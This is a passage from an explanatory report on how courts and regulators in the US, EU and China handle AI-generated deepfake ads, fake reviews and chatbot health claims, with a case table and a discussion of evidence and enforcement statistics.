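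Courts also disagree about ads that the platform didn't help to write. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta over Facebook ads that falsely showed him endorsing gummies made with CBD, a cannabis extract. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Huckabee Suit Against Meta Over Fake CBD Ads* reports that the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence but dismissed the case because Arkansas law holds a company liable only if it knowingly used someone's likeness. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that Huckabee could proceed, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Huckabee Suit Over Fake CBD Endorsements* (2026). A doctor whose face appears in a deepfake ad could try to rely on that ruling.

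Suing over unpaid posts looks harder. A California judge dismissed a suit over TikTok's and YouTube's tools for reporting harmful videos, largely under Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, according to TikTok's lawyers, King & Spalding (2025). An American professor who, like David Taylor-Robinson, reported a fake and saw it stay online might therefore have little chance against the platform.

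Platforms that lose an early argument about Section 230 may now have to wait longer to appeal. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states said it couldn't hear such an appeal from Meta until the lower-court case had ended, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. The cost of defending a case for years could lead more platforms to settle.

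### Platform duties in Europe

In the EU, the Digital Services Act says a platform isn't liable for hosting other people's illegal content until it knows about it. It must then act quickly. Platforms must provide a way to report illegal content, and the largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It recently accused Meta of doing too little about fraudulent ads. The accusation concerns how Meta runs its whole service, so it doesn't depend on proving that any particular ad is false.

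A host can lose its protection from liability by taking an active part. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a marketplace that promotes sellers' offers or optimises how they look. A platform whose AI writes the advertiser's copy seems at least as active.

In March 2025, a German appeals court in Frankfurt ruled on two nearly identical deepfake ads in which the doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen seemed to recommend a weight-loss product. The court held that once Meta knew about the first, it should have looked for and blocked the second without another complaint. The ruling helps victims when an ad is copied, but a seller can use AI to change the script, background and clothing in every version. It isn't clear how different a video must be before the victim has to complain again.

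### Fines in China

The Beijing case began with consumer complaints. A company had used AI to put the face and voice of Li Zimeng, a presenter on the state broadcaster CCTV, into a video claiming that a fish oil product had medical benefits. The market regulator in the city's Haidian district dealt with the case in June 2025 and made it public that October. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists news reports that describe the case as the city's first false-advertising case involving AI. The company was fined 200,000 yuan, according to one of the headlines.

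Another headline describes the product as fish oil "candy". If it was legally an ordinary food, the seller couldn't have claimed that it treated disease, even with a real presenter and good evidence. Using a fake presenter made the violation worse and much easier to prove.

China's Advertising Law sets fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan for a false ad when the authorities can't work out what the advertising cost. If Haidian used that range, its fine was the minimum. A company that sells thousands of packets might treat such a fine as a business expense, although a repeat offender faces a heavier penalty.

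In 2026 attention moved to livestreams. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* describes invented experts, false "medical grade" claims and synthetic backgrounds that misrepresented where products came from. Software wrote this summary, which mentions penalties without giving company names or amounts, so it is weak evidence of how severely regulators punished anyone.

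Under China's E-Commerce Law of 2019, a platform is liable together with a seller if it knows or should know that the seller is infringing consumers' rights and doesn't take the necessary steps to stop it. For products that affect life and health, the platform can also be liable for failing to check the seller's qualifications.

### Outcomes so far

| Case | Who was pursued | Role of AI | Legal ground | Outcome |
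|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humann v. Ambrosia | Brand | Invented doctors in creators' videos | Competitor's false-advertising claim | Filed February 2026; Ambrosia contests it |
| TruHeight | Brand and owners | Bot profiles with software-generated comments | Deception; reviews and testimonials rule | Proposed order, April 2026; $4 million, partly suspended |
| NextMed | Brand and principals | None reported | Deception; unfair billing | Final order, December 2025; $150,000 |
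| Medvi | Brand | Invented doctors in ads, though the reported objections concern other claims | Misbranding | Warning letter, February 2026 |
| Rytr | Toolmaker | Generated reviews | Means to deceive; unfairness | Order of December 2024, cancelled December 2025 |
| Bouck v. Meta | Platform | Allegedly generated ad text and images | Fraud and negligence | Dismissed June 2026 |
| Hirschhausen and Meta | Platform | Deepfake of a real doctor | Personality rights | Partial win for the doctor, March 2025 |
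| Beijing fish oil | Seller | Deepfake of a presenter | False advertising | 200,000 yuan fine, 2025 |

### Proving what the seller said

A buyer who sues over a false claim usually has to show what the claim was, which can be difficult even when the ads were recorded. In *Ledesma v. Hismile*, customers sued a teeth-whitening company over social media ads with allegedly falsified before-and-after pictures. Tushnet (2026) explains in *What particularity is required when an ad campaign has zillions of possibly algorithmic variants?* that the company cut the same clips into so many different orders that customers couldn't say which version had persuaded them. One customer had seen about sixty ads before buying.

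In September 2025 the judge dismissed the complaint because it lacked the details that American federal courts require in fraud claims, but she let the customers try again. If they could show a long campaign in which every ad carried the same message, they might not have to identify each ad, because otherwise a company could escape liability by making enough versions.

The judge was stricter about influencers and reviews, because the customers hadn't alleged that all of them were fake. A campaign's use of AI could help a plaintiff here, because if every "customer" in it is synthetic, every testimonial is false and it matters less which one the buyer saw.

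Live replies and private chats fit this approach less well because there may be no common message. If the agent's standing instructions were to reassure everybody, they could provide one, but the buyer would need a court order to see them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A retailer whose chat agent calls a cream safe for eczema would have trouble making the same argument. The passenger had kept a screenshot, which may be enough evidence for a single customer's claim, but many shoppers don't save their chats.

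Record-keeping duties vary. China's livestream platforms must keep their recordings for at least three years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep ads in a public archive for a year after they last appear, but the archive does not have to include the content of ads removed as illegal, and it does not cover private chats with a shop. In the United States, Meta's public ad library generally shows ordinary commercial ads only while they are running, and no general federal rule requires shops to save their chats. A company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but it may have deleted the conversation by then. FTC orders usually require record-keeping, but only from companies the agency has already acted against.

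There are good reasons not to keep chat records forever. Chats about rashes, pregnancies and medicines are sensitive, and shoppers in California have sued retailers for recording chats without consent. A reasonable rule might require shops to tell shoppers about the record, give them a copy, restrict employees' access and delete it after a fixed period. The record should include the product information and instructions the model had at the time. Without them, an investigator could see that the agent called a cream fragrance-free, but not whether that claim came from the catalogue or the model.

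### Why few cases can mean very different things

The number of cases is a poor measure of how often AI sellers break the law. A regulator would bring five cases in a year if ten sellers broke the law and it found them all and pursued half. It would also bring five if 10,000 broke the law, it found 1% of them, and it had the staff to pursue one in twenty of those.

The FDA's letters about GLP-1 drugs show how much enforcement depends on detection and priorities. The agency sent more than 40 in late 2025, 30 in February 2026 and another 25 in June, according to figures from the American Med Spa Association and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026). These counts don't show that sellers of weight-loss drugs lie more than sellers of joint supplements. The claims were on public websites, where officials could read them, but officials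 can't review a chat agent's private answers that way. FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), one of the February letters, is based on a website review two months earlier.

In December 2025, the FTC sent its first ten warning letters under the reviews rule in response to consumer complaints. Complaints help find hidden fees but seldom reveal that a capsule doesn't work. Other disputes end without a ruling on the evidence. When the National Advertising Division questioned Asutra's claims that its magnesium body butter relieves pain and improves sleep, the company dropped them for "business reasons unrelated to the challenge", Simpson Thacher reports. Buyers will see fewer such claims as a result.

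The cases are also limited evidence of harm. Regulators can act against a deceptive claim without proving that it injured anyone. The FTC didn't allege that TruHeight's supplements physically hurt children, but it didn't need to find out, so the lack of an allegation doesn't show that nobody was hurt. The $4 million judgment against TruHeight doesn't measure injury, and most settlements leave the allegations unproved.

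To estimate how common violations are, a regulator would have to check shops that nobody has complained about. It could randomly choose 200 shops that use chat agents, have trained testers ask each agent the same questions about eczema, pregnancy and prescription medicines, and save every answer. Repeating the test each year would show whether a fall in enforcement cases came from fewer false claims or from fewer investigations.
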